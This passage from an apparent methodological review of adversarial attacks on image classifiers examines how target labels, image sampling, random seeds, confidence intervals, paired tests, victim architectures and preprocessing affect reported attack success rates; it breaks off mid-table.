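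### Choosing the target label

In a targeted attack, the experimenter also chooses a target class for each image. Guo and colleagues drew it uniformly at random. Chen and colleagues drew it uniformly from the incorrect labels, and for each image they gave every attack the same target and the same starting picture from the target class. Keeping these fixed matters for decision-based attacks because Chen and colleagues suspect that an unlucky starting picture can trap the attack far from the source image. The NIPS 2017 set comes with a target label for each image, which keeps the targets the same from one paper to the next.

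Random targets are usually unlike the source image. A beagle's random target is another dog only 12% of the time. An untargeted attack can take the nearest exit, and the more classes there are, the closer that exit is likely to be compared with a random target. The median l2 norms for HopSkipJump after 20,000 queries fit this explanation:

| Dataset (ResNet victim) | Classes | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
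|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.84 | 10.95 | 13.0 |

The images in the two CIFAR datasets are the same size, so image size doesn't affect the comparison between them. ImageNet's images are much larger, and the targeted attack on them was still far from finished at 20,000 queries, which accounts for some of ImageNet's higher ratio.

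Two other rules choose the target label using the victim's scores for the unaltered image. The experimenter ranks the wrong labels from most to least likely and takes either the middle one or the last. A median-ranked target should be about as hard as a typical random one, but difficulty should vary less between images because no image gets a target close to its true class by chance. The least likely label is meant as a hard case, and success rates for it should be lower. It also depends on the victim, so two victims attacked on the same image may have different targets, which could explain a difference in their success rates. If the victim gives the same few classes the lowest score on many images, the targets will be concentrated in those classes, and the results will be correlated, just as they are when the images come from a few source classes.

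Balancing the source classes doesn't balance the pairs of source and target classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, so 1,000 images with random targets cover each pair about 11 times on average. ImageNet has 999,000 pairs, and 1,000 images cover at most about 0.1% of them. Random targets still give an unbiased average over all pairs, but on ImageNet the sample is far too small to show which pairs are easy to attack. Papers that use random targets should publish the list of targets so that later papers can test attacks on the same ones.

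## Experiments that redraw the test images

A success rate measured on 1,000 images would be slightly different on another 1,000. Two groups of researchers measured this variation by redrawing the test images while keeping the attack and the victim model fixed. One found gaps of more than 12 percentage points between draws, and the other found very little variation. Sampling error explains most of both results, because the first group reported the most extreme of 10,000 draws and the second reported the typical spread across five draws.

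### Seven networks and 19,025 images

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found that papers on ImageNet attacks most often use 1,000 images. To see how much the choice of images matters, they collected the 19,025 validation images (38% of the validation set) that seven networks all classify correctly. The networks range from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to two vision transformers, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L.

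The experiment used three transfer attacks: projected gradient descent (PGD), MI-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. PGD takes repeated small steps along the sign of the surrogate's gradient and stays within an l-infinity limit, here 38/255. MI-FGSM is the momentum method that won the 2017 contest. Each of the seven networks served as surrogate for the other six, which gives 42 surrogate-victim pairs and 799,050 combinations of pair and image. MI-FGSM fooled the victim in 67% of these combinations, PGD in 22% and Carlini-Wagner in 14%.

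The test favored the attacks because the experimenters checked the victim models after every step and kept the smallest change that fooled each one. An attacker without access to the victim model can't do this.

They also changed the images without any attack, by adding two kinds of random noise and by uniformly brightening or darkening them, again by at most 38/255. About half of the images (9,615) got a wrong label from at least one network. This criterion is loose, because each image got several tries with each kind of noise and all 76 possible brightness shifts, and one mistake by any of the seven networks was enough. Even so, PGD transferred far more often from these fragile images than from the other 9,410.

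Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, looked up the stored results for those images, and repeated this 10,000 times. They report that the lowest and highest draws differ by up to 12.5 percentage points in transfer success, 1.01 in mean l2 norm and 0.03 in mean l-infinity norm.

Their supplementary tables show larger gaps than the first two figures, which both come from a single case, PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L. The gap in success reaches 13.6 points for PGD from AlexNet to SqueezeNet, another small network. The gap in l2 norm reaches 2.9 for MI-FGSM from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, although MI-FGSM's norms are about three times as large as PGD's.

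### What chance alone produces

For a given surrogate and victim, each image either transfers or doesn't, so the success rate in a random draw of n images has a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/n), where S is the success rate over the whole pool. With S at 50% and 1,000 images, this is 1.58 percentage points, and there is about a 5% chance that a single draw differs from S by more than 3.1 points. Among 10,000 draws, the lowest and highest should each lie about 3.85 standard errors from the average, so the expected range is 7.7 standard errors, or about 12 points.

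The table compares this prediction with four of the published ranges for PGD. The last column is calculated from the average success rate, then reduced by 3% because each draw takes a twentieth of the pool.

| Surrogate and victim | Average success | Lowest and highest draw | Range, points | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 44.7% | 38.7%, 51.2% | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 67.2% | 61.7%, 74.0% | 12.3 | 11.1 |
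| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 23.9%, 35.2% | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 41.2%, 54.8% | 13.6 | 11.8 |

Sampling error, calculated from only the success rate and the sample size, explains most of the range in every row. The range would be about as wide if every image had the same 45% chance of transferring, so it doesn't show that some images are more fragile than others.

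The range also grows with the number of draws. At a 50% success rate, the expected range is 3.7 points for five draws, 7.9 for 100 and 12.2 for 10,000. For someone who draws one sample, the standard error is a more useful measure than the range.

The gap of 1.01 in mean l2 norm is probably sampling error too. The mean covers only the images that transferred, about 450 per draw. Chance would produce a gap this large if the norms had a standard deviation of about 2.8 across images, which is plausible for norms that average 6.5.

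### Easy and hard images

Non-random draws give better evidence that selection matters. Ozbulak and colleagues wanted to predict which images are fragile without attacking them, so they divided each unaltered image's second-highest class probability by its highest. A photograph with 0.55 for "tabby cat" and 0.40 for "tiger cat" has a ratio of 0.73, and a ratio near 1 means that the top two classes almost tie. With PGD, the ratio correlates at 0.58 with the number of pairs on which an image transfers, and at −0.64 with the l2 norm of the perturbation required. The ratio accounts for roughly a third of the variation in transfer counts.

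When the test images came only from the tenth of the pool with the highest ratios, PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L succeeded on 72.8% of images on average, compared with 27.5% for the lowest tenth. The figures were 86.0% and 52.6% from ViT-L to ViT-B, and 94.0% and 5.6% from AlexNet to SqueezeNet. Random draws from the full pool would practically never give such results, since 27.5% is 11 standard errors below the average of 44.7%.

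Selecting test images non-randomly can greatly change an attack's success rate. For example, an experimenter who keeps only images that the victim model classifies with high confidence will make attacks look weaker than they are on the excluded images.

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest removing images from both ends. They report that removing the lowest and highest quarters shrinks the range of success rates from 12.5 to 7.6 points for ViT-B to ViT-L, but only from 12.3 to 10.1 for ViT-L to ViT-B. The drop to 7.6 is puzzling, and the paper doesn't explain it. Success on the remaining 9,511 images averages 42.0%, so 10,000 random draws should still span about 11.4 points. Filtering can reduce the variation in norms, because it removes images with extreme norms, but it can hardly reduce the variation in a success rate near 50%. It also changes what the rate describes, because it leaves out half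 of the images.

### Five subsets in BlackboxBench

In a smaller experiment, Zheng and colleagues drew five random subsets of the ImageNet validation set, each with one image from each of the 1,000 classes, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of each attack's success rate and query count. The standard deviations were small, and the attacks ranked in the same order as in the main results. They concluded that one such subset is enough to reflect an attack's performance.

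The standard deviations had to be small. Zheng and colleagues give a bound under which the standard deviation of an average over 1,000 images is at most the range of possible values divided by 2√1,000. This bound is 1.58 points for a success rate and 158 queries for a query count capped at 10,000. The results of Zheng and colleagues are compatible with those of Ozbulak and colleagues, because five draws with a standard deviation of 1.58 points would usually span less than 4 points.

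The evidence for stable rankings is weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues ranked the attacks by their mean success rates over all five subsets. Each mean is based on 5,000 images and has a standard error of at most 0.7 points. Results from a single subset could still reverse the order of two attacks whose true success rates are one point apart. Five subsets also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, whose true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

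When Zheng and colleagues compared five images of the same class, the results varied widely. This is consistent with the stable averages, because at a 50% success rate the outcome for one image has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and averaging over 1,000 images divides that by about 32.

To find out why some images resist every attack, they sorted images by the number of queries needed and called the top 30% hard. They then plotted the decision boundaries of a ResNet-50 around a few examples. The hard images lay far from any boundary, while the easy ones lay close to one or had several around them. Each plot is a flat slice through a space with about 150,000 dimensions, so the plots are more an illustration than a proof. The pattern agrees with the probability ratio, which is low when the network gives one class a much higher probability than any other.

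*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses a similar measure to estimate robust accuracy from a small sample. It attacks 500 random images and finds the gap between the two highest scores that best separates robust images from fragile ones. It then applies this threshold to all 10,000 test images without further attacks. The paper reports accurate estimates for the classifiers it studied, but the method relies on the score gap tracking an image's distance to the decision boundary, which has to be checked for each model.

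### Intervals for success rates and medians

A paper that tests one sample can still report how uncertain its success rate is. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true rate for about 95% of random samples. The textbook version, S ± 1.96 standard errors, fails for attacks that succeed on every image, because the standard error is then zero. *Position* (2025), written about tests of language models, finds that intervals of this kind cover the true rate too rarely in small samples and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

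$$\frac{S+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The table gives this interval for the sample sizes that Chen, Brendel and Guo and their colleagues used on ImageNet.

| Observed success rate | 100 images | 250 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 43.8% to 56.2% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 85.7% to 93.1% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
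| 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 98.5% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

These figures assume that the experimenter drew the images independently, so they are too narrow for a sample with many images from a few classes.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for transfer attacks on chatbots that accept images, using 100 images per victim model. Against one victim, its attack succeeds on 85% of images (interval 76.7% to 90.7%) and the best earlier attack on 84%. The paper advises caution about such a small lead. Against another victim, the rates are 70% and 20%, and the intervals are far apart.

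Sorting the norms is enough to get a confidence interval for the median norm. In a sample of n norms, the number below the true median has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. With 100 tosses, the number of heads is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, so the interval from the 40th to the 61st smallest norm contains the true median with that probability. If the 100 norms run evenly from 0.1 to 10, the median is 5.05 and the interval is 4.0 to 6.1. With 1,000 images, the interval runs from the 469th to the 532nd norm. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it still works if some attacks fail and get an infinite norm.

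The quartiles that Chen and colleagues plot as error bars show how much the images differ from each other, not how uncertain the median is. If the sample grew from 100 images to 10,000, the quartiles would stay about the same distance apart, while the interval for the median would become about ten times narrower.

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Separate confidence intervals can miss real differences between attacks. At success rates near 50%, two attacks tested on different samples of 1,000 images must differ by about 4.4 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If both attacks run on the same images, a smaller difference is enough, because a sample with unusually many easy images raises both success rates. The invented results below are for two attacks on the same 1,000 images.

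| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| A fails | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

A leads by 85% to 82%. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate samples gives the difference a standard error of 1.66 points and a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.3 points, so B might really be as good as A. A paired analysis uses only the images on which the attacks disagree. If b is the number that only A solves and c the number that only B solves, then

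$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error is now 0.94 points, and the interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9, which excludes zero. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion, because 90 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 30 only about 0.2% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance. Pairing helps whenever the two systems tend to succeed on the same items, and the images that resist every attack in BlackboxBench suggest that attacks do. But in a language-model example with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference only from 11 points to 8.

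*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a paper on defending classifiers with random noise, reports accuracy on 200, 500 and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy was about two points lower on the 200-image subset than on the larger sets. Better training settings still improved accuracy by about three points at every sample size, because the subset was harder for both versions of the defence.

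A paired comparison needs each attack's result on every image, which a paper doesn't have if it copies another attack's success rate from an earlier publication. Shirian and Vadaei (2026) avoid this in *Don't Waste the Noise* by running every attack themselves on the same correctly classified images, 1,000 for each ImageNet model.

The right statistical test depends on the data. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) uses McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no results, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired counts, and a test of two proportions for independent samples. The Wilcoxon test ranks the paired differences by size, so it would suit norms or query counts if both attacks succeeded. If some attacks fail, the experimenter can count the images on which each attack found the smaller norm and leave out the images on which both failed.

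The same paper corrects its results for the number of comparisons, which matters in a large benchmark. For example, the 29 query attacks in BlackboxBench form 406 pairs. Without a correction, about 20 of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all 29 attacks were equally good.

### Random seeds

Most black-box attacks make random choices, so they can succeed on an image in one run and fail on it in the next. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices. Wang separates the corresponding kinds of noise in tests of language models, and the same split works for attacks. Let s_x be the probability that the attack succeeds on image x, averaged over seeds. If the random choices for different images are independent, the variance of the measured success rate in one run is

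$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat S)=\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\operatorname{Var}_x[s_x]+\operatorname{E}_x[s_x(1-s_x)]\Bigr)=\frac{S(1-S)}{n}$$

The first term comes from the choice of images and the second from the seeds. If an attack always succeeds on half of the images and never on the others, changing the seeds has no effect, but the success rate still varies between samples of 1,000 images with a standard deviation of 1.58 points. If the attack instead has a 50% chance of success on every image, the seeds cause all of the variation. Rerunning an attack on the same images therefore measures only the second term, so a tiny spread between seeds is no evidence that other images would give the same result.

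*Square Attack* (2019) reports ten runs of its attack on 1,000 images, each with a different seed. The table compares the spread between seeds with the standard error from the formula above.

| Victim and norm | Measure | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, l2 | failure rate | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Robust digit network, l-infinity | robust accuracy | 87.0% | 0.1 | 1.06 |
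| Robust digit network, l2 | robust accuracy | 16.0% | 1.4 | 1.16 |

In the second row, almost all of the spread comes from which images were drawn. In the third, the spread between seeds is larger than the total spread the formula allows. The estimate from ten runs may be too high, or the attack may have applied the same random choices to many images at once, so that the runs on different images weren't independent.

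Seeds can matter more for query counts. The Square Attack averaged 638 queries on ResNet-50 in the l2 test, with a standard deviation of 12 between seeds. On the robust digit network under l-infinity, it averaged 299 with a standard deviation of 47. The paper suggests this is because a lucky start makes more difference against a robust model.

Averaging K runs per image divides the variance from the random seed by K but leaves the variance from image sampling unchanged. For a fixed total number of runs, attacking new images once is therefore better than attacking the same images repeatedly, though a few repeats are worthwhile to estimate how large the seed effect is. Repeats also help when the test set is fixed, as with the 1,000 images of the NIPS 2017 set, and the aim is only to compare attacks on those images, because there is then no image sampling error.

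The experimenter should average the results across runs rather than count an image as solved if any run succeeds. An attack with a 50% chance of success on an image has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but those runs give it five times the query budget.

### Images outside the pool

Redrawing the test images shows only how much results vary within the pool they come from. Ozbulak and colleagues drew from a common image set that contains only about half of the images a ResNet-50 classifies correctly and probably favours images that are hard to attack. An attack's success rate on all correctly classified images could therefore be well above its average on the pool, and repeated redraws from the pool would not reveal the difference.

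BlackboxBench has the same limit. Its five subsets all come from the ImageNet validation set, although Zheng and colleagues present them as a test of whether results generalise across datasets. The subsets show that the benchmark's results would hold for another sample of ImageNet photographs. An experimenter would have to run the attacks again to find out whether the results also hold for satellite images, medical scans or photographs with a different list of classes.

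## Comparing results across victim architectures

Changing the victim model can alter a success rate far more than drawing a new sample of test images does. Song and colleagues tested several attacks on eight ImageNet classifiers, allowing 100 queries per image. MCG-Attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images but MambaVision, a newer network, on only 20.9%. The victims in published tests also differ in training, accuracy and input size, any of which could affect the result, so architecture may not fully explain such gaps.

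An architecture is the way a network combines information from different parts of a picture. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 combine neighbouring pixels and repeat this over many layers. Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 cut the picture into patches and let distant patches influence each other directly. State-space models process the patches as a sequence and update a running summary at each step. Hybrids such as MambaVision combine state-space and transformer layers.

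### The design of BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench, published in a journal in 2025, provides the largest body of evidence on this question. Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in shared code, so that two attacks of the same kind differ only in their core steps. They ran 14,950 evaluations, counting each combination of attack, victim, dataset and setting once. The four settings are untargeted and targeted attacks, each under l2 and l-infinity limits. Transfer attacks account for 13,332 of the evaluations, score-based attacks for 988 and decision-based attacks for 630.

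The paper tests query attacks on ImageNet against five victims with ordinary training and three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. It limits perturbations to 3 in the l2 norm and 0.03 in the l-infinity norm, and allows up to 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one. Its summary charts for query attacks use ResNet-50 as the only victim, so the overall ranking, with MCG-Attack first among the score-based attacks, is based on that network alone. A separate comparison covers the other architectures.

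### Which victims took the most queries

For that comparison, Zheng and colleagues used untargeted l-infinity attacks and divided the average query count by the success rate. This ratio gives too little weight to failed attacks, but correcting it would probably widen the gaps between victims, because those with high ratios also tended to have lower success rates. The table shows the results alongside each victim's clean accuracy.

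| Victim | Clean accuracy | Queries per unit of success |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | low |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | low |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | mixed, high for some attacks |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | high for most attacks |
| ConvNeXt | 83.6% | high for most attacks |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers. The paper's text calls the victim ConvNeXt-T, but its list of models has the larger ConvNeXt-S, and the accuracy in the table is for ConvNeXt-S.

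Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to architecture. They argue that complex networks have smoother, less fragmented decision boundaries, and they plot each victim's boundaries on a plane through three random images. Like their plots of hard and easy images, these are only illustrations. Complexity also doesn't explain the VGG-19 result well, because VGG-19 has about 144 million parameters, five times as many as ConvNeXt-T. And with only five networks, any property that separates the top two rows from the bottom two, as clean accuracy does, would explain the result equally well.

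The victims rank in a different order under a different kind of attack. Gupta and colleagues ran STROKE, their attack with thin coloured rectangles, against seven ImageNet victims with a limit of 10,000 queries and a nominal 2% of the image covered. They count each failed attack as 10,000 queries, so dividing their average query count by the success rate gives the number of queries spent per success.

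| Victim | Type | Success rate | Average queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 100.0% | 176 | 176 |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 100.0% | 180 | 180 |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 99.8% | 592 | 593 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 99.6% | 653 | 656 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 98.4% | 780 | 793 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 98.4% | 796 | 809 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 95.2% | 1,131 | 1,188 |

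In both studies, VGG networks were easy to attack and ViT-B/16 was hard. The results differ for ResNet-50, which took more queries than ConvNeXt-B here. Both results could be right, because a network can resist faint noise better than visible marks. But neither study is enough to conclude that ConvNeXt is more robust than ResNet in general.

DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 have essentially the same architecture and differ mainly in how their developers trained them, yet the attack needed twice as many queries per success against ViT-B/16. It also failed on about 24 of 500 images against ViT-B/16 and on one against DeiT-B, which is too large a difference to attribute to which images were sampled. Architecture can hardly explain these results, and training may not fully explain them, because the two networks came from different software libraries, each with its own preprocessing.

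### Separating architecture from training

BlackboxBench also uses ready-made networks from public collections, some trained with older recipes and some with newer ones. The ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy was trained with an older recipe. Newer recipes, which use longer training and stronger data augmentation, raise the same architecture's accuracy above 80%. Transformers and ConvNeXt are usually trained with newer recipes. Some public networks were also pretrained on much larger datasets before their ImageNet training.

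The attacks may also be better tuned to older networks. Zheng and colleagues took each attack's settings from its original paper where they could, and they varied the settings for decision-based attacks by dataset and norm but not by victim. Many of these attacks date from when nearly all victims were convolutional. If their inventors tuned them on a ResNet, some of the extra queries needed against a transformer may come from poor tuning.

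In a controlled comparison, researchers would train networks of similar size on the same data, with the same recipe, input size and preprocessing. They would train each architecture several times with different random seeds, since robustness can vary between runs. They would then attack all the networks on the same images under the same limits, and put equal effort into tuning the attack for each.

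A training recipe that suits transformers may not suit a ResNet, so using the same recipe for both can have a drawback. Training every architecture with every recipe avoids this problem. Suppose an attack's success rate against a ResNet is 80% with the old recipe and 60% with the new one, while against a transformer it is 70% with the old recipe and 55% with the new one. Someone who downloads a ResNet trained with the old recipe and a transformer trained with the new one sees a gap of 25 points. When both models use the same recipe, the gap is 10 points with the old recipe and 5 with the new one.

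The supplement to BlackboxBench comes closest to this design. Zheng and colleagues compare ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, using each of the six networks as both surrogate and victim for transfer attacks. With one common attack, the best surrogate for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, apart from that network itself, was the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B. The ordinary ResNet-50 did worse, although it has the same architecture as the victim. Likewise, the best surrogate for the ordinary ConvNeXt-B was the ordinary Swin-B, a transformer. So for transfer, sharing a training method mattered more than sharing an architecture. The main exception was the ordinary ResNet-50 as a victim, since attacks from every surrogate fooled it fairly well.

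Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of perturbations between ordinary and adversarially trained networks to the image frequencies each kind relies on, which range from broad shading to fine texture. Ordinary networks use most frequencies except a few, such as the very lowest. Adversarially trained networks rely mainly on those few, so a perturbation that exploits one kind of network largely misses the frequencies the other uses.

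This experiment still isn't fully controlled, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 comes from a different research group than the other two models and has a clean accuracy of 64.0%, compared with about 76% for the others. Adversarial training is also a much bigger change than switching between two ordinary training recipes. The experiment shows that training can matter more than architecture, but not how much of the gap between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary ViT-B/16 comes from training.

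Matching victims by clean accuracy would not solve the problem either. The ordinary ResNet-50 and the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B both classify about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, but they differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to attack.

### Transfer between families

Researchers often expect a transfer attack to work best when the surrogate resembles the victim. In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li and colleagues argue, for example, that an attack computed on a convolutional network may exploit textures that a transformer doesn't rely on, so they designed JAD to target image regions that matter to both architectures.

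Zheng and colleagues tested the expectation with three networks from each of four families: the convolutional ResNet and ConvNeXt, and the transformers ViT and Swin. They used each network as a surrogate against all twelve, including itself, which gave a 12-by-12 grid of success rates. Every family was vulnerable when the surrogate was the victim itself. Transfer was substantial within every family but irregular between families. Images computed on ConvNeXt transferred best to ResNet, as expected, but transfer was also high between ConvNeXt and Swin, although one is convolutional and the other is a transformer.

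Results from Song and colleagues show the same link between ConvNeXt and Swin. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, DiffAttack's images fooled Swin 88.2% of the time and MambaVision 83.8%, compared with 81.4%, 78.9% and 67.1% for the three ordinary convolutional victims. With Swin as the surrogate, ConvNeXt was the most vulnerable of the other models, ahead of both remaining transformers.

ConvNeXt resembles Swin as much in its training recipe as in its design, so these results don't show which similarity is responsible. Zheng and colleagues state that they assume training data and objectives are fixed across their grid, but even if so, the training recipes differ. The grid does show that knowing whether a victim is convolutional or a transformer isn't enough to predict transfer. The claim that attacks rarely transfer between the two types holds for some pairs of families but not others.

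Zheng and colleagues propose a measure called Adversarial Divergence as a better predictor. They fit a statistical model of the perturbations likely to fool each network, then calculate how much the models for two networks differ. Pairs with a low divergence had high transfer rates. This explains less than it seems to, because two networks fooled by the same perturbations will have both a low divergence and a high transfer rate almost by definition. The measure also requires scoring many perturbations on the victim, which a pure transfer attacker can't do.

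### Input size and preprocessing

Inception-v3 usually takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, while most other ImageNet networks take 224 by 224. This matters for l2 norms, which grow with the size of the picture. For the same root-mean-square change per value, the norms at the two sizes have the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{3\times 299^2}}{\sqrt{3\times 224^2}}=\frac{299}{224}\approx 1.33$$

An l2 limit of 3 allows a root-mean-square change of 1.97 grey levels in a 224 by 224 image but only 1.48 in a 299 by 299 image. If a test uses the same limit for both sizes, the victim that takes the larger images will look more robust. Raising the limit to 4 for the larger images would restore the same average change. The query counts compared above were measured under an l-infinity limit, which doesn't need this correction, so this effect can't explain Inception-v3's results there.

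Equal average changes don't guarantee equal difficulty, though. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to seven sizes from 32 to 400 pixels a side, attacked them with the same l-infinity limit of 0.03, and found that attacks succeeded less often on small pictures. They argue that fewer pixels give the attacker fewer directions to choose from, so the nearest part of the decision boundary tends to be further away. But a fixed l-infinity limit also allows a much smaller l2 norm on a small picture, and the networks may behave differently on sizes that were rare in their training data. The experiment changes all three factors at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of directions.

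The simplest way to make norms comparable is to measure them on one fixed version of each source image, with a common size and pixel values from 0 to 1, and to apply any resizing, cropping and normalisation that a victim needs after the perturbation, as part of the query. Normalisation subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet, so a pixel change of 0.03 becomes 0.13. If the experimenter measures norms after normalisation, the same perturbed image gets different norms for victims that normalise differently.

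Recent papers partly follow this order. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) tests a decision-based attack on six classifiers and defines its l-infinity limit on values from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues perturb ordinary pixel values and normalise only when they query the victim. Song and colleagues shrink all their images from 299 to 224 pixels a side.

Resizing an image after the attack can remove some of the perturbation, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. Cropping removes some too. A common pipeline scales an image to 256 pixels a side and keeps the central 224, which is 77% of the area. If an attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over the whole image, only 87.5% of its l2 norm reaches the victim. The result should include both effects if the deployed classifier would also resize and crop. An experimenter who wants to study the network alone can instead attack at the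 network's input size and report the root-mean-square change alongside the l2 norm.

### Which images, and how many

Victims with different clean accuracy are also evaluated on different images. Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet images regardless of whether the victims classify them correctly, but they define the success rate of query attacks only over images that the victim initially gets right. At the published accuracies, that leaves about 761 images for ResNet-50 and 836 for ConvNeXt, and some of ConvNeXt's additional images are probably close to its decision boundary.

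A common image set removes this difference, but it favours easy images and shrinks sharply if one victim is inaccurate. The five victims with ordinary training could share at most 742 of the 1,000 images, because VGG-19 gets no more than that right. Including the least accurate adversarially trained network, which gets 43.5% right, would cut the set to at most 435. The comparison between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt would then depend on which images a much less accurate network classifies correctly. Separate common sets for the ordinary and the adversarially trained victims are better. Papers should report success on both the common set and each victim's own set, along with clean accuracy and the number of images in each set.

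*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026), a study of medical images, shows what can go wrong when clean accuracy is left out. The study ran seven attacks on four convolutional networks and three transformers, using five l-infinity limits from 2/255 to 32/255. Its four datasets covered tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. Each network served as a surrogate for every network in its group, including itself, which makes 2,240 configurations for the convolutional networks and 1,260 for the transformers. The study didn't test transfer between the two groups.

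Average transfer success rates were 91.1% to 93.4% between different transformers and 72.0% to 82.4% between different convolutional networks. When the perturbation limit increased sixteenfold, average transfer success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. Curl and colleagues conclude that success is largely independent of the perturbation's size and that evaluations need several measures.

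A more ordinary explanation for the flat curves is that the networks already misclassified most images before the attack. They had been trained on ImageNet, whose classes are everyday objects and animals, with no further training on medical images, and the paper doesn't explain how their outputs were turned into diagnoses. Curl and colleagues attacked whole test sets and defined success as the share of images misclassified afterwards. A network that guesses at random among the nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time before any attack. If clean accuracy is 15%, this success rate can only vary between 85% and 100%, provided that misclassified images stay misclassified.

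The paper gives no clean accuracy, so readers can't check this. But the flat curves are unusual. In BlackboxBench, the success rate of one score-based attack against ResNet-50 rose from 27% at a perturbation limit of 1/255 to 100% at 32/255, and transfer attacks also improved steadily as the limit grew. The paper's advice to report several measures is sound, but its results are weak evidence that perturbation size doesn't matter, or that transformers are easier targets in medicine.

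The scale of the perturbation limits is also uncertain. Curl and colleagues normalised pixel values to between −1 and 1, which doubles every change, and they don't state whether the limits apply before or after normalisation. If they apply afterwards, a limit of 8/255 is equivalent to 4/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

### Averages over victims

Many papers reduce results for several victims to one average. If s_v is the success rate against victim v and w_v is the victim's weight, the average is

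$$\bar S=\sum_v w_v\,s_v,\qquad \sum_v w_v=1$$

An ordinary mean of success rates across victims gives every network the same weight, so families with many members dominate. In BlackboxBench's transfer tests on ImageNet, 14 of the 17 victims are convolutional and three are transformers. A gain of ten percentage points against every transformer would raise an attack's average by only 1.8 points, compared with 8.2 points for the same gain against every convolutional network.

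In the invented example below, attacks A and B face three convolutional victims, one transformer and one state-space model.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional victims | 90%, 88%, 86% | 80%, 78%, 76% |
| Transformer | 30% | 50% |
| State-space model | 40% | 45% |
| Mean over five victims | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| Mean of the three family averages | 52.7% | 57.7% |
| Average rank | 1.4 | 1.6 |
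| Lowest success rate | 30% | 45% |

A has the better ordinary mean and average rank, while B has the better family mean and worst-case result. A has the higher weighted average whenever the convolutional networks get more than about 56% of the total weight and the transformer and state-space model split the rest equally. The ordinary mean gives the convolutional networks 60% only because the experimenter chose three of them among the five victims.

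Family averages keep the number of networks in a family from deciding the result, but they depend on how the families are defined. ConvNeXt could be grouped with ResNet because both are convolutional, or with Swin because attacks transfer well between the two. Ranks keep one victim with extreme results from dominating, but they ignore the size of each lead. They also depend on which other attacks are tested. Suppose attack C is added and scores 60% on each convolutional victim, 40% on the transformer and 42% on the state-space model. The average rank is now 1.8 for A and 1.6 for B, so B moves ahead even though the success rates of A and B are the same as before.

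The worst-case success rate is useful to someone who needs an attack that works on any victim. Adding victims can lower this rate but never raise it, so worst-case rates from papers with different numbers of victims aren't comparable.

Real rankings change in the same way. Song and colleagues compared their attack with several earlier ones, including DIFAttack and CGAttack, both of which use knowledge from surrogate models. The averages below are calculated from their published success rates.

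| Victims | DIFAttack | CGAttack |
|---|---|---|
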